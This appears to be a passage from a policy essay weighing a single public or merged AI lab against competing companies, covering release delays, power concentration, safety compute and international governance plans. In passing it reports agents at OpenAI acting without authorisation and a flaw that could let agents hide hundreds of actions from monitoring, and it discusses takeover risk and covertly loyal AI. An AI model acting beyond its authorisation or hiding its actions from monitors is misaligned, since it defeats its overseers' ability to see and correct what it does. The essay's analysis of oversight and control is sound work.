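### What outsiders would see

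A company's products let the public find out roughly what its models can do, but a lab with nothing to sell could keep that secret. Employers, schools and banks now get access to each new model within a few months and can adapt to its faults while it is still fairly weak. Anthropic's staff used one model for at least three months in 2026 before customers could. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the next model the public sees after a three-month delay would be trained with about 1.5 times as much compute as the last. After a 16-month delay, it would be trained with about 8.5 times as much.

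Davidson and Hadshar worry about power as well as surprise. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell better systems sooner and at lower prices. With only one project, everyone else would have weaker AI than the project's leaders, and fewer outside experts could notice if those leaders misused their AI.

But outside inspectors can find problems too. Some of the most alarming events of 2026 happened inside OpenAI's research systems. The Straits Times reports that the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which ordinary users would probably never have discovered. A public lab could let in the same inspectors, but inspection depends on the lab's cooperation, and METR and Redwood hadn't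 verified OpenAI's repairs.

There is also a safety argument against releasing models. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals, who could use them to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Released models also help competitors, who can train on their answers, as MiniMax reportedly did with Claude's. So gradual releases give society more time to adapt but give rivals a chance to catch up, which leaves less time for a pause.

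Forethought has suggested a compromise in which the leading lab would have to sell access to models close to its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Effective compute counts better methods as extra compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add another fivefold gain, the models whose weights are sold would be about nine months behind the lab's best. Selling access would be safer than selling weights, because the lab could still refuse a request or cut off a customer.

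### What the government tells the lab to do

This assumes that the lab would use its extra compute to make models more capable. A government could instead tell it to spend that compute on safety. Suppose the companies had been using half their chips for customers, and the merged lab gave that half to safety research. Capability research would then gain only from pooling, and the lab would be five or six months faster instead of nine. If the lab also trained no faster than the companies had, dangerous systems would arrive in month 24 as before, and a seven-month pause would be possible.

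The objection about speed would then disappear, but so would the claim that a public lab would reach superhuman AI sooner, because the same chips can't be used for both speed and safety.

Some safety measures would use only a small part of this compute. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. If a lab needed 20% more total compute to run similar monitoring everywhere, the increase would equal just over a month and a half of growth at the fourfold rate. It is less clear how much compute researchers could use productively on the harder problem of controlling a system more intelligent than they are.

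A company can also favour safety. When OpenAI tightened its security in August, it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new systems. But Katzke and Futerman warn that a race encourages governments to move resources from research on control to research on capability. A public lab that began with half its chips on safety might move them to capability research at the first sign of Chinese progress.

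A single public lab in the US could progress somewhat more slowly than China without losing its lead right away. If the US had a seven-month lead and its lab advanced at 80% of China's pace, the lead would last 35 months. That might be enough time to negotiate an agreement, but the government would have to keep to the slower pace even as its lead shrank every month.

The existing American programme, the Genesis Mission, doesn't suggest that a government would choose to go slowly. The order that created it, quoted in CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, says that it will further "America's technological dominance and global strategic leadership". Genesis mostly applies AI to science, so the order may be a poor guide to the rules a government would set for a frontier lab. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, would tell their proposed public lab not to pursue AGI.

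Instructions can also change. Davidson and Hadshar note that checks on a single project would be a matter of policy, which a government can reverse. A later president who wanted to race could order a cautious public lab to do so, and would already have most of the industry's chips and researchers in one place.

### Is one project a good idea?

Davidson and Hadshar call it "very unclear" whether merging Western projects would be good, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. The people who controlled the only advanced AI in the West could find it easier to seize control of the government, and might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. Katzke and Futerman share this worry and think the haste and secrecy of a race would make proper oversight unlikely.

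Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that a merger would do much to prevent an AI takeover, because they expect China to speed up in response and think the US could regulate several companies well enough. They put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who put that risk at 50% could accept all their other judgements and still want the longer pause.

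They would also view a merger more favorably if China lacked the compute to respond. That looks more likely now than when they wrote, given DeepSeek's trouble getting good chips. But China has not yet had to respond to an American project that merged all the leading labs, so its progress so far is weak evidence of how fast it could go.

Those who favour a public project, such as Ackerman, mostly care about who controls the technology. Altman, quoted by the discussion site SoylentNews, said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this was likely.

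Forethought's January 2026 plan for an international project addresses speed most directly. Its author expects larger training runs to bring AGI sooner, but would "gladly trade" that for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. The author thinks pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Sharing the project among democracies would make it harder for one country's leader to become a dictator, though the author admits the arrangement would be unusual and might lead to slow or poor decisions.

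Under the plan, the US would hold a simple majority by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need more than that, but the plan doesn't list a pause in training among them. The US might therefore be able to keep training even if every other member objected. The other founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, including those in the US, so they could stop the project if they were willing to use them against their most powerful ally.
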